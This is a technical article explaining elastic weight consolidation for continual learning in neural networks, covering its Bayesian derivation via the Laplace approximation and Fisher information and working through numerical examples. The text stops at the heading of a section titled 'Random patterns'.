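# Elastic weight consolidation and its Bayesian justification

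## Before 2016: forgetting, posteriors and curvature

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training one neural network on several tasks in succession. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training on a second task tends to ruin performance on the first. EWC adds a penalty to the second task's loss that holds each weight near its old value, more tightly the more the weight mattered for the first task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They also justified it using Bayesian statistics, interpreting the penalty as an approximation of what the old data would have contributed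 to the loss if they were still in the training set.

Most of the ideas behind elastic weight consolidation predate it. Researchers had documented catastrophic forgetting by 1989 and were using the Laplace approximation for neural networks by 1992, and two psychologists tried a similar penalty in 2002.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the standard example of forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. Within the first five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by 15.

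People forget more gradually. French contrasts this result with a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, whose subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then had to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly.

A network can forget one task after learning another even when it has the capacity for both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that forgetting does not occur if examples from both tasks are mixed together during training, because the weights then have to suit both tasks at once. Forgetting comes from training on the tasks one after the other. Training on task A ends at one setting of the weights, training on task B moves the network to another, and B's loss does not depend on whether the new setting still works for A. Bigger networks have not solved the problem. *Continual Learning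 and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep all the old examples and mix them into later training. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, called dependence on constant retraining unacceptable both for practical purposes and as a model of mind. People do not need to meet an old fact again to remember it. The practical objection is the one that carried over to machine learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the number of memories to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. French's own remedy in the 1990s was to make the network's internal representations sparser, so that new and old patterns shared fewer active units. This reduced the interference, but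 the network generalised somewhat less well to new examples.

### Posteriors over weights

Ordinary training produces one good setting of the weights. Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over all settings. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $D$ for the data. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed labels if the weights are $\theta$. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses which weights were plausible before any data came in, and the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ which are plausible afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

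$$\log p(\theta\mid D) = \log p(D\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on the weights, so it plays no part in finding the best ones.

Everyday training already fits this scheme. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy summed over the examples, is exactly $-\log p(D\mid\theta)$. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight, then $-\log p(\theta)$ is $\sum_i\theta_i^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The highest point of the posterior, its mode, is therefore the weight setting that minimises

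$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \theta_i^2 ,$$

and this is training with weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights. (The loss here is a sum over examples. Code that averages the loss instead has to divide the second term by the number of examples too.) Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh make the same identification and add a caution: finding the mode is not really a Bayesian procedure, since the rules of probability give no licence to swap a distribution for a single point.

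That caution is central to forgetting. Suppose two weights both end training on task A at 0.7. Moving the first to 0.6 might severely harm performance on the task, while the second could move to 5 with no noticeable effect. The mode is 0.7 for both weights, but the posterior is narrow along the first and wide along the second.

Now let the data arrive in two batches, $D_A$ and then $D_B$, independent of each other given the weights. Bayes' rule becomes

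$$p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B) \;\propto\; p(D_B\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_A).$$

The posterior after one batch of data becomes the prior for the next. The right-hand side therefore expands to a product of the original prior and one likelihood factor per batch. Because the order of the factors doesn't matter, exact updating on A and then B gives the same posterior as updating on B and then A, or on both at once. Anyone who could store $p(\theta\mid D_A)$ exactly could delete task A's data without losing any information it contained about the weights.

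The exact posterior is impossible to store for a neural network of any substantial size, because it is a function on a space with one dimension per weight and has no convenient formula. We can only store an approximation.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) for this method. MacKay wanted error bars on a network's weights and outputs and an objective way to compare models, and he was not studying how networks learn tasks in sequence.

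Iain Murray and Arno Onken give the recipe in the University of Edinburgh's *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression*. Let $E(\theta)$ be the negative log posterior, up to a constant, and find its minimum $\theta^*$. The slope there is zero, so for a single parameter the Taylor series begins

$$E(\theta) \approx E(\theta^*) + \tfrac12 H(\theta-\theta^*)^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the second derivative at the minimum. A quadratic negative log probability belongs to a Gaussian, in this case one with mean $\theta^*$ and variance $1/H$. The curvature $H$ is thus the precision, the inverse of the variance.

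A coin makes a workable example. It has come up heads 8 times in 10 throws. Let the parameter be the log-odds $w=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability of heads; like a network weight, $w$ can be any real number. With a flat prior on $w$,

$$E(w) = -8w + 10\log(1+e^w),\qquad E'(w) = -8+10q,\qquad E''(w)=10\,q(1-q).$$

The slope is zero at $q=0.8$, which corresponds to $w^*=\log 4\approx 1.39$. The curvature there is $10\times0.8\times0.2=1.6$. The approximate posterior is therefore a Gaussian with mean 1.39 and variance $1/1.6=0.625$, or a standard deviation of 0.79.

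This posterior has an exact form, so the error is easy to see. The true distribution is skewed to the right, with mean 1.59 and standard deviation 0.88. Converted back to probabilities of heads, the Gaussian's central 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.95 and the exact one from 0.52 to 0.97, so only the Gaussian interval includes a fair coin. With 800 heads in 1,000 throws, the difference is negligible. The Gaussian mean is 1.386 and the exact mean is 1.388, and both standard deviations round to 0.079. More data make the posterior more sharply peaked, so the Taylor series only has to be accurate over a narrower range.

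The choice of log-odds affects the result. Applying the same method to $q$ itself, with a flat prior on $q$, gives a Gaussian around 0.8 whose 95% interval extends to 1.05, an impossible probability. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, showed that the approximation depends on the parameterisation in general, and that the softmax basis (the extension of log-odds to more than two outcomes) can improve on working with the probabilities directly.

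Neural networks are a harder case than coins. Murray and Onken list several ways the Gaussian approximation can fail, all relevant to networks. The posterior has many separate modes, and a Gaussian covers only one. In high dimensions, there are many directions that only a few examples carry information about, so the posterior along them can be lopsided, as it was for the coin. Along some directions, parameters trade off against one another and the predictions hardly change. The curvature there is close to zero, and where it is exactly zero, the Gaussian has no finite width.

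Approximating at every step also makes the result depend on the order of the data. Suppose the ten throws come in two batches, 7 heads in 8 and then 1 head in 2. We fit a Gaussian to the first batch, discard the batch, and use the Gaussian as the prior for the second. The new mode is 1.29, or 1.33 with the batches reversed, while the exact mode is 1.39 in either order. The errors are small for a coin. They arise because the Gaussian fitted to the first eight throws has the right curvature at its own mode, 1.95, but the wrong curvature at the mode for the combined data.

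### Hessian and Fisher information

With many weights, the curvature of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a matrix called the Hessian, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$. The diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight, and the others describe how weights interact. The Laplace Gaussian has covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the full negative log posterior, including the prior. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and much of the later work on EWC concerns which parts of it to keep.

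The Fisher information is a different matrix that often stands in for the Hessian:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)^{\top}\right].$$

The Fisher information matrix can be computed by taking an input, drawing a label from the network's own predictions, and computing the gradient of that label's log probability with respect to the weights. The outer product of this gradient with itself is a matrix, and the Fisher information matrix is the average of these matrices over inputs and sampled labels.

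The second derivative of $-\log p$ equals the outer product of its gradient minus $\nabla^2p/p$, a term that averages to zero over labels drawn from the model because probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. So $F$ is the average Hessian of the loss per example when the labels come from the model. If the model's predictions match the true label frequencies, the Hessian of the summed loss over $N$ examples is close to $NF$. For the coin the agreement is exact, since one throw has Fisher information $q(1-q)=0.16$ at the mode and ten throws have 1.6, the curvature found above. When the model fits poorly, $NF$ and the Hessian can differ. The Fisher information never has negative curvature, whereas a Hessian can, and computing the Fisher information takes only first derivatives. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave both properties as reasons for using it.

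### Earlier uses of the same ideas

Opper and Winther (1999), in *A Bayesian approach to on-line learning*, turned sequential updating into an algorithm. For each new example, the algorithm updates the approximate posterior by Bayes' rule. The result is generally no longer Gaussian, so the algorithm projects it back to the best-matching Gaussian before the next example. They showed that this procedure is asymptotically efficient, meaning that with enough examples its estimates become as accurate as any method's could be. They applied it to a single-layer network, which is unusually easy to handle because the output depends on the weights only through a weighted sum of the inputs, so averages over a Gaussian reduce to integrals in very few dimensions. Networks with hidden layers don't allow this simplification. Tracking how the weights vary together also requires storing a number of values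 that grows with the square of the number of weights.

Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan (2003), in *Laplace Propagation*, used the less computationally demanding Laplace approximation and avoided the problem of order. They treated the posterior as a product of factors, one for each subset of the data, and kept a quadratic approximation to the logarithm of each. To refine a factor, they multiplied its exact form by the approximations of all the others, found the mode of the product, and recomputed the factor's approximation there. They cycled through the factors until nothing changed. They proved that the fixed points of this procedure are exactly the local optima of the true posterior. In the coin example, revisiting the first eight throws once, with a quadratic approximation for the last two, moves the mode from 1.29 to 1.386, which matches the exact answer to three decimals.

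Revisiting an earlier factor requires the data it was computed from. Eskin and colleagues had all their data throughout and wanted to break a large optimisation into manageable pieces. They tested the method on Gaussian processes and support vector machines, which both rely on measures of similarity between examples. With data in chunks of roughly 500 samples, the Gaussian processes converged in fewer than three iterations when the factors were updated one after another. Using the method to initialise support vector machines made training up to four times faster in some cases and slower in others. The experiments did not include neural networks. A learner that has discarded its old data can make only one pass over the factors, and the guarantee about local optima does not cover a single pass.

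The nearest thing to EWC came out of psychology. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, proposed to approximate the old task's error around the old weights $w_0$ by a quadratic, and then to train on the sum

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(w-w_0)^{\top}H(w-w_0) + E_{\text{new}}(w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the past counts. The old patterns were supposed to be gone, so the question was where to get $H$. They borrowed a device from Anthony Robins, who in 1995 had fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these "pseudopatterns" into the new training data. French and Chater used the pseudopatterns only to measure curvature. The second derivative of a squared error has two parts, a product of first derivatives and a part proportional to the error itself. For a pseudopattern the target is the network's own output,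 so the error is zero and the second part drops out:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_{\text{patterns}}\;\sum_{\text{outputs}} \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_j}.$$

For a network with Gaussian noise of unit variance on its outputs, this is the Fisher information summed over the pseudopatterns, which have random inputs in place of the real ones. French and Chater argued from the Taylor series and did not describe it as Fisher information or use a prior or posterior.

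Their first test used two sets of four patterns, chosen to interfere as much as possible although one network could learn all eight. The network had 8 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, and $\alpha$ was 8. After training on the second set, the average error on the first was 0.80 with ordinary training and 0.38 with the quadratic term. The network still answered 10.25% of the old items correctly with ordinary training and 67.5% with the quadratic term. In the second test, a network learned the party affiliation of 20 members of the US Congress from their votes, one member at a time, with a new quadratic term before each new member. The final average error on all 20 was only 0.05 lower than with ordinary training. But relearning was quicker, taking an average of 16.9 passes through an item instead of 30.8, and the authors concluded that forgetting still happened but was shallower.

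These networks were tiny, and the method would have struggled with large ones because the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. French and Chater reckoned that the number of pseudopatterns must also grow with the number of weights, and they already had too few. With one output, 100 pseudopatterns can constrain at most 100 directions, and the first network had roughly 300 weights, so about two thirds of the directions carried no penalty. The pseudopatterns also used uniform random inputs, which may be adequate for eight binary features but look nothing like photographs, and the method needs the curvature on the data the network actually handles. To reduce the computation, French and Chater suggested an approximation from Le Cun's work of the late 1980s that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, one number per weight, so that the resources needed would grow in proportion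 to the size of the network. They left testing it to later work.

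## 2016: the penalty and its derivation from Bayes' rule

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added the same kind of quadratic term to the new task's loss as French and Chater had, but with one number per weight in place of a full matrix. To learn task B after task A, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the change in weight $i$ from $\theta^*_{A,i}$, its value at the end of training on task A. $F_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for task A, calculated at $\theta^*_A$. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is a single number for the whole network. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) still starts from this formula and lists image classification, object detection and instruction tuning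 (training a model to follow written requests) among its current uses.

The word "elastic" comes from a comparison with springs. Each term of the penalty has the form of the energy in a stretched spring of stiffness $\lambda F_i$ that connects the weight to its old value, the anchor. Training on B converges where the slope of B's loss along each weight balances the pull of that weight's spring. A weight with $F_i=0$ has no spring, so B's loss alone determines its value.

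The penalty only helps if some setting of the weights near $\theta^*_A$ works for both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well on a given task, which makes it likely that one of the good settings for B lies close to $\theta^*_A$. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it gets weaker as the network gets smaller or the number of tasks grows.

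### The algorithm

For two tasks, the procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network on task A in the usual way and save a copy of the final weights, $\theta^*_A$.
2. Keep the weights fixed and go through A's examples again. For each example, compute the gradient of the log probability of a label with respect to every weight, and square each component. The average of these squares for weight $i$ is $F_i$.
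3. Delete A's data.
4. Train on task B, starting from $\theta^*_A$, with the penalty added to B's loss.

Step 2 has to square the gradients before averaging them. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of individual examples always average to zero, so the average can't measure a parameter's importance. For the coin with 8 heads in 10 throws, the mode is $q=0.8$, where the gradient of the log probability with respect to the log-odds is $0.2$ for each head and $-0.8$ for each tail. These gradients average to zero over the ten throws, but their squares average to $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64=0.16$, which is the Fisher information per throw.

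The original paper describes $F$ as easy to calculate but gives no recipe, and in particular does not specify whose labels to use. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, reported having learned that the values came from the "true" Fisher information, in which the labels follow the network's own predictions. For a classifier we can calculate this without drawing any labels at random. As van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, writes it,

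$$F_i=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{x\in D_A}\;\sum_{y}\;p(y\mid x,\theta^*_A)\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta^*_A}\right)^{2},$$

where $N_A$ is the number of examples in A's dataset. For every input, the inner sum includes all the classes, each weighted by the probability that the network gives it.

Step 4 needs only a small change to ordinary training. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, compare the penalty to weight decay towards the old weights instead of towards zero. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent becomes

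$$\theta_i\;\leftarrow\;\theta_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_B}{\partial\theta_i}-\eta\lambda F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}).$$

Taken alone, the last term multiplies a weight's distance from its anchor by $1-\eta\lambda F_i$ at each step. Maltoni and Lomonaco warn that the weight overshoots its anchor if $\eta\lambda F_i$ is greater than 1. If it is greater than 2, the distance grows at every step and training diverges. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=1000$, the penalty halves the distance for a weight with $F_i=0.05$. A weight with $F_i=0.15$ lands on the other side of its anchor at half its previous distance, and one with $F_i=0.25$ lands on the other side at 1.5 times its previous distance.

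A few large Fisher values can therefore limit $\lambda$ for the whole network. In an image classifier, Maltoni and Lomonaco found that the distribution of Fisher values had a long tail, with only a few weights at the top. They capped the values at 0.001, which rules out overshooting for any $\lambda$ up to $1/(0.001\,\eta)$, or 100,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. However, the most important weights then all have the same stiffness.

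EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, $F_i$ and $\theta^*_{A,i}$. If a network has 10 million weights and each number takes four bytes, the weights occupy 40 MB and EWC needs another 80 MB, however many examples task A had.

The running time grows linearly with the number of weights and the number of examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues contrast this with ELLA, a 2013 algorithm by Eaton and Ruvolo that also uses a quadratic penalty but has to invert matrices with as many rows as there are parameters. During training on B, the penalty adds only a few arithmetic operations per weight to each update. Most of the extra time goes into step 2. With one label per example, this step takes one forward and one backward pass for each example, while the exact formula needs a separate gradient for every class. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, normally returns only the combined gradient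 of a batch, so programs that square individual gradients must often process the examples one by one.

Van de Ven timed this on a standard test that splits the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Training took 53 seconds without EWC, 121 seconds with the exact Fisher values from all the training data, and 58 seconds with values calculated from only 500 examples per task. With small colour photographs and a larger network, the corresponding times were 627, 972 and 668 seconds. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used a sample in their Atari experiments, calculating the Fisher values from 100 small batches of recorded play. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) skips the additional pass by replacing $F_i$ in the penalty with the running average of squared gradients that many optimisers already keep to adjust their step sizes.

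### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty in about a paragraph. Huszár (2017) supplied the missing steps in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, and the derivation here follows his. It depends on six assumptions, numbered below in the order they are used.

The logarithm of Bayes' rule for two batches of data is

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B\mid D_A).$$

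The first term on the right is $-\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$, which we can compute from B's data alone. The second is the log posterior after task A.

*Assumption 1: the two datasets are independent given the weights, and one set of weights serves both tasks.*

Without independence, the first term would be $\log p(D_B\mid\theta,D_A)$, which we could not compute after deleting A's data. The second half of the assumption matters when tasks conflict. Suppose that A labels a picture "cat", B labels the same picture "dog", and the network is not told which task it is performing. Bayes' rule treats the labels as two noisy observations of one underlying function. With equal evidence for both, the exact posterior favours weights that give each label a probability of one half, which is wrong for both tasks.

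The last term contains no $\theta$, so it has no effect on the best weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote it as $\log p(D_B)$ instead of $\log p(D_B \mid D_A)$. Huszár corrected the mistake and explained why it is easy to make. Data that are independent given the weights are still dependent when the weights are unknown, because each batch is evidence about the weights and therefore about the other batch. For example, if we start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, the chance of heads on the second throw is $1/2$ before we see the first throw and $2/3$ after the first comes up heads. The same mistake appears in *AFEC* (2021), a later method for continual learning, and in Aich's tutorial *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021), which justifies it by calling the two tasks independent. Nothing else in either derivation depends on the mistake.

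The next step is to replace the posterior after A, which we cannot store, with its Taylor series around $\theta^*_A$:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx c+g^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*_A)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*_A)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $g$ is the gradient at $\theta^*_A$ and $H$ is the Hessian there.

*Assumption 2: training on A reached a mode of the posterior, so that $g=0$.*

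$\theta^*_A$ only needs to be a local minimum of A's regularised loss for the linear term to vanish. If training stops before reaching one, the linear term remains and $\theta^*_A$ is the wrong anchor, because it is not the lowest point of the quadratic. In one dimension, the two points are $g/H$ apart, where $g$ is the remaining slope and $H$ is the curvature. For a given slope, the error is therefore largest along the flat directions. With a slope of 1, the anchor is off by 0.1 if the curvature is 10, and by 10 if the curvature is 0.1.

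*Assumption 3: the negative log posterior stays close to quadratic over the whole distance that the weights move during training on B.*

The usual defence of the Laplace approximation, that it improves with more data, does not show that it is accurate where EWC uses it. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites the standard result that the approximation's relative error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ for $n$ examples, under certain regularity conditions, and argues that the large datasets of deep learning therefore make it more accurate. This result concerns integrals over the posterior, which depend mainly on a region around the mode that narrows as data accumulate. EWC uses the quadratic approximation wherever task B pulls the weights. If both tasks have ten times as much data, the best compromise between them stays in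 the same place, but the region where the theory guarantees accuracy shrinks.

ReLU networks, the most common kind in this literature, also break the regularity conditions. The theory requires an isolated mode with positive curvature in every direction, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that a symmetry of these networks rules this out for the likelihood. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into the unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the best settings form continuous curves instead of isolated points. This symmetry is part of the redundancy that made Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a solution to B near the solution to A.

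The error of the quadratic approximation is easy to compute for a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $u$ and outgoing weight $v$, both positive, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The squared-error loss is $\frac12(uv-1)^2$. At $u=v=1$ the loss is zero, all four entries of the Hessian are 1, and the quadratic approximation is $\frac12(\Delta u+\Delta v)^2$, where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes in the two weights. Moving to $u=2$, $v=0.5$ leaves the true loss at zero, but the approximation gives 0.125. Moving to $u=v=2$ raises the true loss to 4.5, but the approximation gives 2.

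With $g=0$, we only need to find $H$, which is the sum of the Hessian of A's loss and the curvature of the prior.

*Assumption 4: the Hessian of A's loss equals $N_A$ times the Fisher information.*

The Fisher information is an average per example, hence the factor $N_A$. Under this assumption,

$$H\approx N_A F+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}I ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a Gaussian prior over each weight and $I$ is the identity matrix. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the Fisher information as equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. Being near a minimum is not sufficient, however. Huszár requires the network to make near-perfect predictions on A, and for regression, *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) requires the differences between predictions and targets to be small. French and Chater's pseudopatterns met this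 condition by construction.

Near-perfect prediction also shrinks the Fisher information. In the coin model the Fisher information is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at $q=0.5$ but 0.0099 at $q=0.99$ and about 0.001 at $q=0.999$. Liu and Chang argue that EWC underestimates the importance of weights because the gradient almost vanishes when a network classifies its training examples correctly and with high confidence. Better performance on A can make the Fisher information a more accurate substitute for the Hessian while weakening the penalty that protects A.

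The choice of matrix is also somewhat ambiguous. Huszár and *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) use the empirical Fisher, which takes the labels from the dataset rather than from the network's predictions. The two versions agree on average if the network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, which the derivation already assumes.

*Assumption 5: the precision matrix is diagonal.*

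Dropping the entries of $F$ off the diagonal gives

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx \tfrac12\sum_i\left(N_AF_i+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2+\text{constant}.$$

The only reason to drop the off-diagonal entries is to reduce computation, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this the most important of the simplifications they made for that purpose. The resulting diagonal penalty is too strict when changes to the weights compensate for one another and too lenient when their effects add up. In the example with one ReLU unit, the off-diagonal entries are as large as the diagonal ones, and dropping them leaves the quadratic $\frac12(\Delta u^2+\Delta v^2)$. This raises the penalty for the harmless move to $u=2$, $v=0.5$ from 0.125 to 0.625 and lowers the penalty for the damaging move to $u=v=2$ from 2 to 1.

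*Assumption 6: we can ignore the prior and replace $N_A$ with a free number $\lambda$.*

This gives the EWC objective, where $\Delta_i$ is again the change in weight $i$ since the end of training on A:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)\approx\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2+\text{constant}.$$

Ignoring the prior has little effect on weights with large $N_AF_i$. Without the prior, however, the Gaussian has infinite width for any weight with $F_i=0$, so it is not a proper probability distribution. The objective can still have a minimum, since B's loss may determine such a weight by itself.

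Replacing $N_A$ is the larger departure from Bayes' rule, which fixes the value of $\lambda$. If $\mathcal{L}_B$ is a sum over examples, then $\lambda=N_A$. Most programs use the mean instead, as does *Rethinking Quantum Continual Learning with Quantum Fisher Information* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which applies EWC to classifiers that run on quantum circuits. Dividing the whole objective by $N_B$, the number of examples in task B, then gives $\lambda=N_A/N_B$. The correct value is therefore 1 for two tasks of equal size, and 10 if A has 60,000 examples and B has 6,000.

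In practice, researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying different values and keeping the best. Kirkpatrick and colleagues settled on 400 for the Atari games. Huszár interprets $\lambda$ as a way to control the quality of the approximation, because with finite data the Laplace Gaussian tends to be narrower than the true posterior. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the solution away from the new task and towards the old weights, as Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) illustrate in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. The best value also depends on how the program computes $F$. Van de Ven found that it differed by orders of magnitude between common ways of averaging the squared gradients. A well-chosen $\lambda$ can correct an error that multiplies all the Fisher values by the same factor, but not errors in their relative sizes. When $\lambda$ is tuned, the penalty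 uses only these relative sizes from the posterior's curvature.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two weights and the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_A=5(\theta_1-1)^2+0.05\,\theta_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_B=\tfrac12\theta_1^2+\tfrac12(\theta_2-2)^2 .$$

Task A has its optimum at $(1,0)$, with curvatures of 10 along $\theta_1$ and 0.1 along $\theta_2$, so its loss rises steeply as $\theta_1$ moves away from 1 but changes little with $\theta_2$. Task B has its optimum at $(0,2)$ and a curvature of 1 along both weights. After training on A, the loss is 0 on A and 2.5 on B.

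We now train on B with the penalty, using A's curvatures as the Fisher values and $\lambda=1$. Along each weight, the objective is the sum of two parabolas. Its minimum is the average of their centres, weighted by their curvatures:

$$\theta_1=\frac{10\times1+1\times0}{10+1}=0.909,\qquad \theta_2=\frac{0.1\times0+1\times2}{0.1+1}=1.818 .$$

The first weight moves only a tenth of the way to B's optimum, and the second moves nine tenths of the way. The table compares this result with plain training on B, a uniform penalty and two other values of $\lambda$. The uniform penalty has a stiffness of 5.05 for both weights, the average of 10 and 0.1.

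| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0, 2) | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| Uniform penalty, 5.05 | (0.835, 0.331) | 0.14 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (0.5, 1.980) | 1.45 | 0.13 | 1.57 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.909, 1.818) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (0.990, 1) | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The uniform penalty preserves A slightly better than EWC with $\lambda=1$, but it prevents the second weight from moving to a good value for B, even though the move would hardly affect A. Weakening the penalty does not solve the problem. A uniform stiffness of 4.02 gives the same loss on A as EWC, 0.21, but a loss of 1.60 on B. The lowest sum of the two losses under any uniform penalty is 1.69, at a stiffness of 2.08. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew the same contrast in a schematic diagram, in which a uniform constraint preserves A but keeps the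 network from learning B.

EWC with $\lambda=1$ is exact in this example because the penalty is identical to $\mathcal{L}_A$. A's loss is quadratic, so its Taylor series has no terms beyond second order. Training on A reached the minimum, the Fisher values are the true curvatures, and there is no prior. No term contains both weights, so the Hessian is diagonal. Minimising the EWC objective is therefore the same as minimising $\mathcal{L}_A+\mathcal{L}_B$, as if we had kept A's data and trained on both tasks together. The minimum of this sum is 0.64.

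The equality no longer holds if we add the single term $0.9(\theta_1-1)\theta_2$ to A's loss. This term doesn't change the loss's optimum or its two diagonal curvatures, so the penalty stays the same and EWC again ends at $(0.909,1.818)$, where the sum of the losses is now 0.49. But the best weights for the two tasks together have moved to $(0.743,2.028)$, where the sum is 0.34.

### The analogy with synapses

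Kirkpatrick and colleagues took their inspiration for EWC, and the word "consolidation", from neuroscience, and did not present the method primarily as Bayesian statistics. *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two processes that protect memories in the brain. In systems consolidation, fast-learning parts of the brain pass memories to slow-learning parts by recalling them, for instance during dreams. Mixing stored examples into later training resembles this. In synaptic consolidation, the connections between neurons that mattered for earlier learning become harder to overwrite. EWC imitates this second process.

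The evidence they cite comes mostly from mice. When a mouse learns a new skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the dendritic spines (small protrusions from a neuron's branches) they sit on enlarge. The enlarged spines persist while the animal learns other things, and the skill lasts for months. Selectively erasing these spines makes the mouse lose the skill. *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* also cites, as background to EWC, the finding that learning two different motor tasks enlarged spines on separate branches of the neurons.

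For each connection, EWC needs the current weight and the mean and variance of the Gaussian that summarises the earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues connect this to Aitchison and Latham's 2015 proposal that a synapse represents uncertainty about its strength as well as the strength itself. They also suggest that the early phase of a synapse's change could correspond to the current weight and the late, consolidated phase to the mean.

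The biological analogy motivated the method, but the derivation does not depend on it. Biology provided the idea of protecting important connections, which is compatible with many definitions of importance and many forms of protection. The penalty is quadratic because it comes from a Taylor series, and it uses squared gradients because the Fisher information replaces the Hessian. French and Chater had derived almost the same penalty in 2002 without appealing to synapses. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also call the success of their algorithm "prima facie evidence" that the same principles may be fundamental to learning in the brain. This evidence is weak, since the derivation would justify the same penalty even if real synapses worked in an entirely different way.

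## 2016–2017: the first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tried EWC on handwritten digits and Atari games. Less forgetting is not in itself evidence that EWC's penalty approximates a posterior, because anything that slows changes to the weights reduces forgetting. The Bayesian account more specifically predicts that weights with larger Fisher values should matter more to the old task, and that changing a weight whose Fisher value is zero should do no harm. Kirkpatrick and colleagues then checked the Fisher values more directly by adding noise to the weights of a trained network.

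### Random patterns

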